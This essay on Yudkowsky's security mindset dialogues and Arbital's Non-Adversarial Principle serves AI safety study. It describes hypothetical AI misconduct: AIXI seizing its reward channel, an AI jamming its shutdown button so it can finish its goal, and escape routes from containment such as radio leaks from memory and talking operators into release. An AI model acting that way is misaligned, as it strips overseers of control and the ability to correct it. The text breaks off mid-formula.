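# Yudkowsky's Security Mindset Dialogues and Arbital's Non-Adversarial Principle

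## From computer security to Arbital's Non-Adversarial Principle, up to mid-2017

Under the Non-Adversarial Principle, a proposed rule for designing advanced artificial intelligence, people should never build an AI that they must then outwit. Eliezer Yudkowsky set out the principle on Arbital, an online reference site. In November 2017 he published two fictional dialogues about computer security that presented many of the same ideas to a general audience. Both the principle and the dialogues borrow from computer security professionals.

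Yudkowsky is an AI researcher who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that works on the safety of AI smarter than people. He published many pages on how to build safe AI on Arbital, a site for crowdsourced explanations, largely of mathematics. Those pages are about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that can reason and act across most domains and may become smarter than its makers.

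Much of the argument depends on the idea of an optimizer, any process that searches many possibilities for those scoring highest on some criterion. Examples include a burglar trying codes on a keypad, a training procedure, and an AI that compares plans. Optimization pressure is the nonrandom selection that an optimizer applies to a system, and it makes rare states likely if they score well. Suppose a wiring fault makes a lock open on one wrong code in a million. Ordinary visitors will probably never enter that code, but a burglar who tries a new code every second will find it within twelve days. The faulty code is an edge case, an unusual input that the designer did not plan for and that may make the system misbehave.

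### Schneier's security mindset

The security expert Bruce Schneier called the habit of looking for such cases the security mindset. In *Inside the Twisted Mind of the Security Professional*, an essay for Wired, Schneier (2008) wrote that good engineering involves thinking about how to make things work, whereas "the security mindset involves thinking about how things can be made to fail." One of his examples is SmartWater, a liquid with a unique identifier linked to one owner. Its makers expected people to paint it on their valuables to prove ownership. Schneier suggested painting his own SmartWater on someone else's valuables and then calling the police. The makers had assumed that whoever owned the liquid also owned the object it was painted on, but the identifier only shows who owned the liquid.

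MIRI's blog post *AI Risk and the Security Mindset* applies the same habit to an AI that sounds harmless. The AI only answers questions in text, choosing whichever answer it predicts will achieve the asker's goal. Viliam Bur, a commenter, pointed out that if asked for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease, it might reply that the patient will inevitably die soon. It predicts that the patient will then despair and commit suicide, which eliminates the disease at no cost. This isn't a malfunction, since that answer ranks highest by the AI's criterion.

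### A precursor from 2001

Yudkowsky had reached part of the later principle well before Schneier's essay. *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001), a book-length treatment of how to design a benevolent AI, includes an interlude called "Beyond the Adversarial Attitude", which starts from tales of djinns and contracts with the Devil. Yudkowsky argued that people raised on such stories treat an AI like a human whose rebellion they fear, and pile up safeguards against things that could happen only long after the AI had started to go wrong. He thought the safeguards would no longer matter by then: "If the AI stops wanting to be Friendly, you've already lost."

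He wanted "unity of will" instead, an AI that generates for itself the wishes an idealized altruistic person would have. He still saw a need for safeguards, since a stray particle of radiation might flip a bit and turn a Friendly AI into something else, and he thought a Friendly AI should itself see that need and help build them. Earlier in the book he also ruled out any solution that depends on the AI having limited intelligence or false beliefs, because he thought such solutions fail in the long run.

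The 2001 text anticipates the principle fairly closely. In both, barriers are secondary and the aim is an AI that agrees to its own safeguards. But the interlude treats the adversarial attitude as a mistake about psychology, in which people project human resentment onto machines, while Arbital treats it as a mistake about what to compute. Yudkowsky was also more confident in 2001, when he expected a Friendly AI to come to accept safeguards more or less by thinking clearly. Sixteen years later, he did not know how to get an AI to accept an off-switch.

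### What carries over from computer security

In *AI safety mindset*, an Arbital page that he and others last edited on 4 August 2017, Yudkowsky took Schneier's habit as his model for thinking about AI. His central example is AIXI, a design for a general intelligence by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter. AIXI is mathematically exact but uncomputable, so nobody can run it. It is useful because people can still work out what it would do. Its only goal is to maximize the number that arrives on its reward channel. Hutter imagined that AIXI's makers would control this number and train AIXI by raising it when AIXI behaved well.

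Nick Hay, a student of Hutter's, pointed out that AIXI could do better by taking the reward channel away from the programmers. Pleasing them earns reward only for as long as they are willing and able to give it. Seizing the channel, along with anything that might ever threaten it, earns the maximum reward permanently. Reward is AIXI's only measure of a plan, so AIXI as specified prefers seizure from the moment the opportunity appears. Like Bur's medical adviser, it does what its formula prescribes.

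More generally, anyone who expects an optimizer with criterion *U* to produce result *x* is implicitly claiming that *U(x)* ≥ *U(y)* for every other result *y* within its reach, though they have usually looked at only a handful of those results. Yudkowsky gives the example of a conference talk in which the AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber suggested that an AI with the goal of compressing its sensory data ever better would take up science and art. Science and art do help with that goal, but the AI could do far better by building devices that encrypt endless streams of zeros and then reveal the key, because data that looked random would suddenly compress to almost nothing. Yudkowsky guessed that Schmidhuber's brain did not really want to find that answer.

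Yudkowsky did not treat AI safety and computer security as the same job. A security engineer has an intelligent enemy from the start, whereas an AI that comes out right is nobody's enemy. What the two share is a hard kind of question, which he put, metaphorically, in the notation of logic. A bridge builder needs a design *d* that stands up:

∃*d* Stands(*d*)

A security engineer needs a design that survives every attack *a* its opponents could think of:

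∃*d* ∀*a* Survives(*d*, *a*)

Requiring a system to withstand every attack makes success harder to achieve and to recognize. A long run of failed attacks makes it more probable that the system meets this requirement, but doesn't prove it.

The page's longest example is a story about a builder who writes a program that performs a dangerous action when it receives the right password and otherwise replies "Nope". He proves mathematically that the program cannot act without the password and can never output anything except "Yep" or "Nope". He inspects the chip's transistors under a microscope. He puts the machine in a fortress, in a room with twelve keys, its own generator, and explosives in case anyone comes through the wall. Only an Ethernet cable leads out. The password is twenty random characters, and the one person who knows it has bodyguards around the clock.

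A cryptographer then explains how to get the password out through the cable. The program checks a guess one character at a time and stops at the first mistake, so a guess with the right first character takes very slightly longer to reject. The attacker tries each possible first character, keeps the one that takes longest to reject, and moves on to the next position. If the password's twenty characters are drawn from the 95 printable keyboard characters, there are 95²⁰ possible passwords, about 4 × 10³⁹. Using timing, the attacker needs only twenty rounds of 95 guesses, with each guess repeated often enough to average out network delays. Yudkowsky cites a real attack of this kind on secure web servers in 2003.

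The builder's proofs were sound, but they covered only the content of the program's replies, and the leak was in their timing. He had also skipped routine precautions, such as storing the password only in scrambled form. By itself, the story shows an amateur missing a hole that professionals know about and can close by making every reply take the same time. Yudkowsky goes further and puts all of humanity in the builder's position. Adapting a remark of Schneier's, he distinguishes security that stops a little brother, security that stops major governments, and security that stops a superintelligence from getting what it wants. He calls the last unobtainable, and adds that even if people had it, they would find it very hard to know that they did.

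The nearest thing he could picture was a machine that reports only whether mathematical statements are provable, and emits no more than twenty bits at fixed times. Even that might leak, because a computer's memory accesses can produce signals on mobile-phone frequencies. A Faraday cage, a metal enclosure that blocks radio, would stop those signals but not leaks nobody had thought of. "Unobtainable" is an extrapolation, since nobody has data on how a superintelligence fares against the best human defenders. His advice is to avoid facing such an adversary at all ("The winning move is not to play"), which has no real counterpart in computer security, where the enemy exists whether one likes it or not. That advice needs only the weaker claim that people could not tell whether their defenses were good enough.

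### The principle, step by step

Arbital's *Non-adversarial principle* turns this into a design rule: "By design, the human operators and the AGI should never come into conflict." The page is undated, but the idea was in place by 18 January 2017, when Yudkowsky last edited *Niceness is the first line of defense*, a short companion page that refers to the principle by name. Arbital's *Principles in AI alignment* asks contributors to reserve the word "principle" for ideas that have already informed more than one specific design proposal and that more than one person thinks are good.

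The argument begins with the responsibility of an AI's makers. Everything that happens inside a computer follows from code that people put there, including whatever an AI does after rewriting itself, so its makers in some sense chose to run whatever it runs.

The next step is to treat the AI as a search. An AI tasked with putting one strawberry on a plate searches possible strategies for one that ends with a strawberry on the plate. These pages often talk about what an AI "wants". In this framing, an AI wants an outcome if its search selects plans because they lead to that outcome.

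Suppose the designers want to keep the AI off the internet, mainly by leaving its computers unconnected. In terms of searches, they are running a search for routes to the internet and arranging for it to return no result. The plan is that "the AI searches, but doesn't find anything". This works only if they have closed every class of route, including classes they never thought of, against a searcher that may be cleverer than they are or merely strange. Even if they have closed them all, they have no good way of knowing it. Arbital gives two examples of surprising routes, phone signals generated by memory accesses and an AI that talks its operators into letting it out, but acknowledges that neither would be a surprise now, because somebody has written them down.

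Yudkowsky also objects that a search for harm wastes computing power even when it fails. Nobody builds a toaster with a heating element and then adds a tiny refrigerator to cool the toast. The stronger objection is that designers can't be sure the search will fail. If they could, few would mind the small amount of wasted computation.

The resulting rule is that no computation that searches for ways to hurt people should ever run, whatever its chances of success. Barriers are still useful as fallbacks in case the main design fails. Engineers build a concrete shell around a nuclear reactor in case the core melts down, but they don't plan to let it melt down and rely on the shell. Similarly, developers should probably keep an unfinished AI off the internet but design it as though it will get access anyway. If the AI ever tries to escape, they should be astonished and look for the strong-seeming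 assumption that failed.

On his page about niceness, Yudkowsky argues that it is practical to imagine at the design stage that the barriers don't exist, because they are a distraction. A designer with a good box in mind tends to think about the box instead of how to build an AI that does not want to hurt anyone, however much power it has.

### Directing, limiting, opposing

An AI can satisfy "never come into conflict" without having perfect values, because a search that never runs does no harm either. Arbital's *Directing, vs. limiting, vs. opposing* distinguishes three approaches, using internet access as an example. Directing an AI means getting it to want the right things in a domain, so that it uses full internet access well. Limiting an AI means that it does not think or act in domains where nobody has finished aligning it. If given an internet connection, it does not use it, because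 its programmers have not whitelisted (approved) that domain. Opposing an AI means assuming that it would do wrong if it could, and stopping it by keeping it on a disconnected computer inside a Faraday cage.

Directing and limiting both satisfy the principle, directing because it would be fine for the search to succeed, and limiting because there is no search. Opposing leaves the bad search running and relies on it failing, so it can only be a fallback. Limiting is less demanding than directing for builders who do not know how to give an AI good values in every domain, but it assumes that they can divide the world into domains and keep the AI's thinking inside them. As the shutdown button will show, that assumption can be hard to satisfy.

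### The Omni Test

In *Omnipotence test for AI safety*, Yudkowsky turned the same demand into a question to ask of any design: would disaster follow if the AI suddenly knew every fact and could bring about any outcome it chose? If so, only a lack of knowledge and power was holding it back, and its makers should have written different code. An AI can pass this Omni Test by noticing that something very odd has happened and suspending itself, even if it would not handle omnipotence well. The page was last edited on 1 April 2016, which makes it the oldest of the dated Arbital pages.

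In Yudkowsky's comparison, NASA engineers discover that an alignment of four planets would crash a rocket's software and make the engines explode. They call this a major bug even if no such alignment is due for a century, because a program that fails in one exotic case is handling some general case wrongly. The test applies the same standard to guesses about what an AI cannot know or do. If programmers plan to watch an AI for sudden gains in ability and press pause when they see one, they are assuming that no gain will come faster than they can react. A design that passes the test has the AI itself detect the gain and wait for approval.

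In the comments under Arbital's *Omnipotence test for AI safety*, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano asked whether an AI made of many interacting subsystems, or a world with many AIs, must stay safe even if one of them becomes omniscient while the others stay as they were. He thought that would be nice to have but rather ambitious. He did not expect huge gaps in power to open up unnoticed in normal operation, so he thought the value of designing for them depended on the empirical question of how plausible they are. He anticipated the objection that if a large enough gap breaks the system, there is little reason to trust that the real gap will be small. He did not find this compelling where people can say fairly precisely how small the gap needs to be.

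Yudkowsky answered the opening question with "Yes!" He argued that if a system becomes unsafe when subsystem A gets much smarter than subsystem B, its designers should have made it detect this and either limit A or suspend itself. He then asked Christiano what mechanism would keep such a system safe. Another commenter said that Christiano had called the scenario unlikely, not safe.

As that remark shows, the main disagreement is over whether safety can rest on a well-supported estimate that some condition will not arise. Christiano was willing to accept this, and the Omni Test is meant to forbid it. He had a point about the effort involved, since the test by itself gives no way to weigh an exotic failure against the work of preventing it. Yudkowsky's remedy also has a problem, because whatever detects that A has pulled ahead is another subsystem, and A may have pulled ahead of that one too.

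### The shutdown button

In *The AI must tolerate your safety measures*, a page last edited on 13 February 2017, Yudkowsky drew the corollary that for every proposed safety measure, designers should immediately ask how to keep it from setting the AI against them. He deliberately aimed only for tolerance, because an AI enthusiastic about its off-switch might act on its own ideas of what the switch is for, or "shut off extra hard". One keen to stay in its box might build a superintelligence outside to make sure that it did. It is safer for the AI to leave the measures alone, but pure indifference fails once an AI rewrites its own code, because it has no reason to copy a safety routine it does not care about into the next version.

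Even toleration is hard to get, because of what Arbital's contributors call instrumental convergence. The same intermediate steps help achieve very different goals, and staying switched on is one of those steps. The site's slogan for this is "You can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". If an AI scores 1 when the coffee arrives and 0 when it doesn't, and there is a one-in-a-hundred chance that somebody presses the button first, leaving the button alone gives an expected score of 0.99. Jamming it gives 1 minus whatever the jamming takes off the score, so the AI does better by jamming the button whenever that loss is less than 0.01, even if it doesn't fear death or dislike its operators.

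The natural response is to patch the AI's goals, and the principle page follows the patches one by one:

- Give the AI a reason to want the button to exist. It keeps the button and tries to make sure that nobody presses it.
- Make it want the button pressed whenever the operators want that. Now it has a reason to work on the operators, so that they never want to.
- Make it want to shut down after a press. It can shut down on schedule and leave behind a second agent to get the coffee.
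- Keep it from thinking about the button at all. But the button is part of the world, and a general search for the best explanation of the world will tend to represent it somewhere.

Each goal patch closes one route, and the search moves to the closest route still open. Yudkowsky calls this pattern "nearest unblocked strategy". The last item limits the AI rather than directing it, but it relies on the assumption about domains, and nobody had shown how to divide up the world so that an AI could understand its surroundings without knowing about one red button on the wall.

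The Non-Adversarial Principle conflicts with the reason for building an AGI. People want a broad, capable search for ways to get things done, and by default such a search contains smaller searches that nobody wants, including one for ways to avoid being switched off. Under the principle, designers should not run these smaller searches, but Arbital described how to run the large search without them as "a major open problem".

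## The first dialogue of November 2017 and what it shares with the principle

The first of the two dialogues, MIRI's *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia*, appeared on 25 November 2017. Yudkowsky wrote it as a conversation between Amber, a philanthropist who wants a more reliable internet, and Coral, a computer security professional. Amber doesn't see why security should be a subject of its own. Programmers already try to stop software from doing things they didn't intend, and a break-in looks to her like just another unintended result.

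### Rare inputs

Coral answers with a calculation. Suppose a program takes in one kilobyte at a time. A kilobyte is 8,000 bits, so there are 2⁸⁰⁰⁰ possible inputs, or about 10²⁴⁰⁰. If 10¹⁰⁰ of them make the program misbehave, a random input has only about one chance in 10²³⁰⁰ of being one of them. Even after a billion random inputs every second since the Big Bang, about 4 × 10²⁶ in total, the program would almost certainly never have misbehaved. But someone who understands the program may be able to construct a bad input directly.

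Amber takes this to mean that programmers must outwit an enemy who may be smarter than they are. Coral calls that almost right: "What matters isn't so much the 'adversary' part as the optimization part." A cleverer attacker gains nothing if a program has no misbehaving states, but if such states exist, any process that selects for them can bring them out. This correction accounts for most of the dialogue's relevance to AI, because a training procedure or a planning AI selects in this way without being an enemy.

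The calculation doesn't show that the attacker will succeed, because someone guessing blindly would do no better than chance. A search needs information to do better, such as the program's code or the tiny delays that revealed the password in Yudkowsky's story about the fortress.

A flaw in FFmpeg, a widely used video library, shows the difference this makes. FFmpeg divides each frame into slices and keeps a table of which slice owns each part of the picture, where 65,535 means "no slice yet". Real video has a handful of slices per frame. If a frame has 65,536, one of them is numbered 65,535, and the program mistakes an empty position for part of that slice and writes outside its memory. Testers had fed FFmpeg millions of randomly generated files and missed the flaw for 16 years. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, report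 that Anthropic's AI model found it. The model typically reads a program's code, guesses where a flaw might be, and runs the program to check. The flaw was minor, and Carlini and colleagues doubted that anyone could build a working attack on it.

### The password file

Coral splits security mindset into two halves. The easier half is "ordinary paranoia", imagining particular attacks, including strange and clever ones, and blocking each. *The Security Mindset* (Schneier 2008, the copy on his own site) is mostly about this half. It suggests asking how one would evade a given security device, and only then how to protect oneself. Coral calls people who lack even this half "happy innocents". One of them might invent a cipher that combines the data with an endlessly repeated password, which is trivial to crack. Asked what could go wrong, the inventor worries that the cipher is so strong that nobody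 could recover the data after losing the password.

The harder half, which Amber suggests calling "deep security", is defending against mistakes in one's own assumptions. Coral explains it with a file of usernames and passwords. An ordinary paranoid imagines somebody reading the file and hides it in a specially protected part of the disk. Hiding it relies on the protection working, and the special code may well have more bugs than most because it runs less often. Amber suggests encrypting the file. But the computer has to decrypt it to check a login, so the key must be on the machine too, and an attacker can steal both. Amber would hide the key somewhere else. Coral asks why not encrypt the key too, and continue until there are seven keys in seven places.

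Coral's own solution is to stop storing passwords. The computer keeps only a one-way hash of each, a scrambled value that is easy to compute from the password and very hard to turn back into it. At login, it hashes whatever the user typed and compares the result with the stored hash. This main defense holds even if a thief reads the file, because the file contains no password to type in. Coral would still protect the file in case the hash function has a hidden weakness, and would add random text (a "salt") to each password before hashing in case a user has picked a weak one.

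Amber concludes that the better defense makes the system simpler. Coral replies that it makes the reasoning about the system simpler. With hidden keys, the computer can still reconstruct every password, so its designers must argue that nobody can trick it into doing so at the wrong moment. Hashes remove the need for that argument. Coral applies the same thinking to rules that require capital letters, digits and punctuation. Such a rule accepts "rA1nbow!" and rejects "correct horse battery staple", which is much harder to guess, so measuring how hard a password is to guess would be better.

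Hashing leaves other assumptions in place, since the password still passes through the computer's memory when the user logs in. A former security consultant, commenting under the forum copy of *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia*, thought designers could avoid this too, because a browser can prove that the user knows the password without sending it. Cryptographers had already published methods for doing this, but nobody was using them, which disgusted the commenter.

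### Layers that fail together

Amber feels that seven keys would be silly but can't say why. Coral explains that the layers aren't independent. Someone who has the encrypted file and the first key has probably found a way to read the disk directly, and can get the other six keys the same way.

Some invented figures show how much this matters. Suppose that 1% of the time an attacker finds a route that defeats every layer at once, and that otherwise each layer fails 10% of the time, independently of the rest. With *n* layers, the chance of a break-in is:

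0.01 + 0.99 × 0.1ⁿ

One layer fails about 11% of the time, two fail together about 2% of the time, and seven fail together about 1% of the time. If the layers were independent and each failed 11% of the time, all seven would fail together only about once in five million attempts. The second layer was therefore worth adding, but the next five lower the failure rate by only about one percentage point, and each needs more code that may contain bugs. If that code raised the shared risk from 1% to 2%, seven layers would be no better than two.

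On Arbital, Yudkowsky gave a historical example of an addition that did harm. In 1926 the German Enigma cipher machine gained a reflector, a part that sent each letter back through the machine's three wheels. This scrambled the letters more, but it also meant no letter could be encrypted as itself, which helped codebreakers a great deal.

A commenter on the forum pointed out that layers add security when no single route defeats them all. Secret sharing, for example, splits a key among several people so that a thief has to get to most of them. The Tor Project, which runs an anonymity network, encourages its volunteers to use different operating systems for a similar reason. Coral would probably agree, since she already accepts that redundancy is useful as long as one main defense is strong enough to hold by itself. The seven keys example argues only against layers that share a weakness.

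Amber also objects that hashing may just be a cleverer idea of the same kind, and another commenter suspected that ordinary and extraordinary paranoia lie on a continuum. Coral concedes that the boundary is fuzzy. It is more useful to ask whether a measure blocks one attack or removes an assumption, which doesn't require settling how many kinds of thinking there are.

### Harmless failures

Coral's next example comes from Ed Felten, a computer scientist who discussed Schneier's essay in *The Security Mindset and "Harmless Failures"*, a post on the blog of CITP, a technology policy center at Princeton. Schneier had noticed that a company selling ant farms would mail live ants to any address a customer wrote on a card. Felten observed that even Schneier had not named a terrible consequence of this, but that someone with the security mindset would be irritated by it and remember it. He used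 the term "harmless failures" for cases where an adversary can make something odd happen, but nothing directly harmful. He warned that clever adversaries can often combine several such failures into something dangerous.

Felten's main example was donotreply.com. Companies that didn't want answers to their automatic emails gave donotreply@donotreply.com as the sender, though they didn't own that domain. Someone registered it and began receiving the replies. Some were automatic notices of undeliverable messages with the original text attached, including bank statements and information about military bases in Iraq. Felten wrote that the companies could have prevented this either by working out which emails might go to that address and seeing the danger, or by deciding to avoid such an oddity even if it looked harmless. He wrote that "the first way protects you if you're clever; the second way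 always protects you."

"Always" is too strong, since people still have to notice the oddity and have time to deal with it. Felten added that somebody is surely cleverer and more motivated than you. Yudkowsky quoted that remark on Arbital but left it out of the dialogue, where Coral's argument doesn't depend on an attacker. The senders believed, without ever checking, that replies to donotreply.com went nowhere. Coral doesn't know what happens to undeliverable email and doesn't want to have to study it, so Coral would rather keep the original text out of the notices or use an address the company controls.

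Some of Felten's readers thought that good engineers already worked this way. One wrote that, given a few billion events, chance is more devious than any human adversary. Another gave a case where the difference between chance and an adversary matters. A program marks the start and end of an attachment with a random 32-byte string and doesn't check whether the string also occurs inside the attachment. It will never occur there by chance. But if the program derives the string from the machine's identity and the time of day, an attacker may be able to predict it and put it there.

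Coral also cites OpenBSD, an operating system built for security, whose developers supposedly treat any bug that might crash the system as a critical security hole. Coral argues that a crash proves the developers' beliefs about their code are false. OpenBSD's own description of its practice is close to this. Its auditors look for ordinary bugs and fix them without first proving that anyone could exploit them. One of the project's slides, *Code Audited for Errors*, reads "Not worth deciding if a bug is exploitable or not". The auditors have sometimes learned months later that a careless mistake they had corrected was exploitable. In other cases, fixing one intermediate step of a complicated attack protected the system from its full effect.

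A bug that Anthropic's model found in OpenBSD in 2026 fits both Felten's warning and Coral's calculation. When one computer sends data to another, the receiver reports which ranges of bytes have arrived, and OpenBSD keeps a list of the gaps. Its code checked the end of each reported range but not the start. Carlini and colleagues call this typically harmless, because a report of bytes −5 to 10 has the same effect as a report of bytes 1 to 10. A second flaw would crash the system if one report closed the only gap on the list and also opened a new one. That looked impossible, because the start of the range would have to be both at or below the gap and above everything received so far. But the byte numbers wrap around like an odometer, and if a range starts about 2³¹ away from the real data, both comparisons give the wrong answer. An attacker could send such a range because nothing checked the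 start.

The flaw had been in the code for 27 years. The model found it in a thousand runs, which cost less than $20,000 in total and produced several dozen other findings. Plura writes in *OpenBSD 7.9*, a report on the system's next release, that the crash has probably never happened in practice. One would expect this from Coral's calculation, since ordinary traffic almost never contains such a range.

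The case also shows that Coral is wrong on a detail. OpenBSD's developers do fix crashes without waiting for proof of danger, but they don't call every crash a security hole. According to the patch note from OpenBSD (2026), invalid reports of this kind could crash the kernel, the core of the system, but the project released the patch as a "reliability fix". OpenBSD's patch list has a separate label for a "security fix", yet it also lists several other crashes that an attacker could cause as reliability fixes.

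### Writing down the safety story

When Amber asks how anyone could learn deep security, Coral offers an exercise and warns that it probably won't work. The exercise is to write down the safety story, meaning the chain of factual assumptions on which your belief in the system's safety rests, check that nothing is missing, and then ask whether you believe each assumption.

Amber begins with "The login system works to keep out attackers", and Coral objects that this only states what Amber wants to happen. "The password is too hard to guess" has the same fault, because "too hard" depends on what you want. Coral was hoping for two neutral statements:

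- Every password has at least 50 bits of entropy.
- No attacker can make more than a trillion guesses in total.

A password with 50 bits of entropy is as hard to guess as a random choice among 2⁵⁰ possibilities, or about 1.1 × 10¹⁵. A trillion guesses would cover less than a thousandth of them. Coral then breaks the second statement into three: that the system rejects guesses less than a second apart, that the attacker gives up within a month, and that the attacker opens fewer than 300,000 connections at once. If the one-second limit applies to each connection, the attacker can make fewer than 2,592,000 × 300,000 guesses in thirty days, or about 780 billion, which is under a trillion.

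All of this is about guesses made through the login page. The former consultant pointed out that a thief who has stolen the hashes can test guesses on other computers, where no such limit applies. The commenter considered any password below 45 bits lost in that case and would be uneasy with anything below 80. At an assumed rate of a billion guesses a second, trying all 2⁵⁰ possibilities takes thirteen days. So the detailed version of Coral's story assumes that nobody has stolen the file, even though the point of hashing was to avoid relying on that. This is a mistake in the example, but it also shows that the exercise is useful, because the missing assumption is much easier to spot once the others are written down.

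Arbital's *Flag the load-bearing premises* describes a similar exercise. If you answer an objection to your safety plan by saying that everything will be fine because of Y and Z, you should mark Y and Z as claims that people may need to debate separately. The page also cautions, as Coral doesn't, that a long list of premises makes any conclusion look improbable, but the opposite conclusion has premises too.

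### The same advice on Arbital

Partway through the dialogue, Yudkowsky steps out of character to recall a conversation about AGI. He had been discussing how to measure an AI's rate of improvement, so that the AI wouldn't do too much unsupervised thinking if a breakthrough came overnight. The other person thought such a fast gain was unlikely. Yudkowsky replied that nobody should have to guess the speed, because the code should be safe at any speed. He then gives advice that closely matches his earlier pages on Arbital.

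| Subject | In the dialogue | On Arbital |
|---|---|---|
| Sudden improvement | Measure it, and suspend the system above a set amount until a programmer has validated the progress | Arbital's page on the Omni Test: have the AI detect gains that nobody has vetted, and pause |
| New abilities | Wait for the operator to say yes, and don't rely on a timely no | The same page: whitelist plans narrowly, so that new options stay unused until users approve them |
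| Harmful searches | Never run a search that will hurt you "if the search comes up non-empty" | Yudkowsky in *AI safety mindset*: never run one that will hurt us "if it comes up positive" |
| Barriers | Add them behind one main defense that should hold by itself | Arbital's page on the principle: add them behind an AI that doesn't try to escape |

The dialogue also includes an unnamed version of the Omni Test, in which an AGI gains "total cosmic powers in one millisecond". Felten's story, OpenBSD and salted hashes had all appeared in *AI safety mindset*, which Yudkowsky last edited less than four months earlier. The main new idea is the distinction between ordinary paranoia and deep security. Arbital described avoiding harmful searches as an open problem, but the dialogue leaves this out and simply tells designers to make sure that no such search runs.

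Both sets of texts make the same two claims:

1. Safety must not depend on out-thinking an optimizer. If a system is safe only because its designers have foreseen and blocked everything that an optimizer might find, they should choose another design and use such blocks only as fallbacks.
2. Optimization pressure finds the cases that designers overlooked. A harmful state that would practically never arise by chance can become likely once some process selects for it, so its rarity under random conditions is no evidence that the system will withstand an optimizer.

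The first claim is advice, and the main reason for it is the second claim, which is factual. But the advice also depends on having a design that avoids the contest of wits and that people can recognize as safe.

### What hashing does not supply

Unlike security engineers, who can't choose their adversaries, AI designers can at least try not to create one, though the shutdown button example showed how hard that may be.

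Some of the dialogue's advice about AGI carries over from ordinary security practice. A forum commenter recognized "default deny", the rule that anything not approved is forbidden, from a security course. OpenBSD follows this rule by shipping with all non-essential services switched off. Services can be listed and switched off individually, but it is far less clear how to list the abilities of an AGI. The automatic pause has a similar weakness. It no longer relies on an operator reacting in time to a gain in ability, but it does rely on the measurement detecting that gain. Yudkowsky accepted this tradeoff, writing that a mistake elsewhere in the system is a better problem to have than a design that hurts you even when it works as intended.

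The analogy is weakest at the hash itself. Hashing replaces the assumption that nobody can read the password file with the assumption that a function is hard to reverse, which cryptographers can study and attack for years before anyone uses it. Yudkowsky proposed building an AI that does not want to hurt us, so that nobody has to assume the barriers will hold. But "the AI does not want to hurt us" is also a very large assumption, and these texts contain no tool comparable to hashing for establishing it. The assumption would also fail Coral's exercise, since it describes what people hope for and not the facts that would make it true.

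Yudkowsky acknowledges this at the end of the dialogue, where he writes that he wants to get beyond "I believe my AGI won't want to kill anyone" and tries a more factual version. It concerns gradient descent, the standard method of training a neural network, which adjusts the network's numerical weights step by step to reduce an error score. Some settings of the weights would produce a network that works out how to kill its programmers. The safety argument would be that training can reach only settings with certain properties *P*, and that no setting with those properties produces such a network. He adds that even this contains too many goals to count as a finished statement. He had nothing to put in place of *P*, whereas Coral, in the password story, could fill the corresponding gaps with 50 bits and one guess a second.

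The texts therefore give good reasons to distrust an AI design that resembles the seven keys, but they don't show that anyone can build one that resembles the hash. In *AI safety mindset*, the answer to someone who wants an operating system that nobody can hack for a century, with the fate of the world at stake, is "Please don't have the fate of the world depend on that." Without an AI counterpart to the hash, a security engineer would give the same advice about an AGI.

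## The second dialogue and the odds that a careless project succeeds

The second dialogue, MIRI's *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve*, appeared on 26 November 2017, a day after the first. Amber comes back to ask Coral how much security mindset matters for a system so new that its builders must invent their own best practices. Coral replies that such a project is in "almost impossibly dangerous territory", where ordinary paranoia will not be enough.

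Amber describes a company that has raised $100 million to build merchant drones, which will fly around countries with poor markets, buying and selling goods and using machine learning to set prices. Coral says the company is really about two things, security and regulatory compliance. The staff intend to start thinking about both once they have a prototype and a small pilot market, because they think any earlier plan would probably turn out wrong. Coral answers that every startup's plan turns out wrong, but that people should write one anyway, to check that their beliefs fit together and to notice when events contradict one of them.

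Mr. Topaz heads the project. When Amber worried that somebody might trick the drones into handing over money, he told her that of course nobody would program them to give money to just anyone. Coral takes this to mean that he pictures the drones working as he intends and never asks how they might fail. Topaz does fear that a competitor will launch first and misuse the technology, but Coral considers that fear much more common and doesn't see it as a sign that he can worry about his own system.

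### Why an adviser would not help

Amber wants Coral to give Topaz a few gentle tips, starting with changes that take little effort. She wants Coral to avoid far-fetched cases, such as an overlong input that overwrites the computer's memory, and not to open with a new programming language or a code review board, because these would slow Topaz down.

One problem is that an adviser whom the investors impose on Topaz has little authority or goodwill, and must win an argument over every inconvenient precaution, such as leaving unneeded services switched off. For a new secure operating system, Coral would want three experienced security professionals working full-time with high authority, one of them a cofounder.

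Choosing the right person is also hard. Coral borrows the startup investor Paul Graham's argument that a chief executive without taste in design can't tell who has it. So if Samsung tried to hire another Steve Jobs, it would end up with somebody good at imitating him. Coral expects Topaz's investors to be fooled in the same way by anyone who talks gravely about security. As evidence she points to the many commercial websites that require punctuation in passwords. Apparently nobody with both the knowledge and the standing told those companies' executives that the rule was silly.

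Amber then thinks of funding a safer competitor. Coral expects the same investors to put another Topaz in charge of it, and the competition would give the first Topaz a reason to rush.

### Why security takes longer

Amber still hopes to add security at the end. She asks whether a programmer could take an operating system that lets anyone in and spend a couple of days adding a password check to every service that faces the internet. Coral says no, because the danger extends to everything an attacker can reach, everything those parts interact with, and everything those interact with in turn. The builders have to make all of it robust, which they can only do if the system is smaller. Coral gives the example of OpenBSD, which can't do a tenth of what Ubuntu, a popular version of Linux, does, because its developers couldn't review that much code or keep that many assumptions in their heads.

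Coral expects a careful project in new territory to take at least two years or 50% longer, whichever is less, than a careless one with the same people and tools. A project that would take one year if done carelessly would take at least eighteen months if done carefully, and a six-year project would take at least eight years. Coral calls this a very optimistic lower bound.

Amber suggests that good practices might make the careful team faster. Coral replies that anyone with the same tools can make a fast, careful method faster still by leaving out the care. Careless teams still ship because they fix the bugs that show up in ordinary testing and leave the ones that appear only under optimization pressure. This argument shows that care brings no speed advantage over an equally equipped rival, but not how large the delay is, and Coral gives no data for the two years or the 50%.

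Some readers disagreed with Coral that everything has to be built robustly. Under the forum copy of *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve*, John Maxwell, who had taken a computer security class, brought up Qubes. This operating system runs programs in separate compartments, so that a break-in to one should not spread to the others. To a first approximation, only the software that keeps the compartments apart has to be flawless. Another reader answered that Qubes can't protect valuable data if the flaw is in the program that handles it, and that information can leak between compartments through timing. This reader also pointed out that the designers of Qubes made security a main goal from the start, gave up some graphics performance for it, and never had to fight for influence within the project. So Qubes is a good counterexample to the claim that everything has to be robust, but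 it supports Coral's view that security can't wait until the end.

### The logistic curve

Amber pleads that raising the project's chance of being secure from 0% to 10% would still be worth a great deal. Coral answers that effort tends to multiply the odds of success, and doesn't add percentage points. If a project succeeds with probability *p*, its odds of success are *p* / (1 − *p*). Help that multiplies those odds by *k* gives a new probability:

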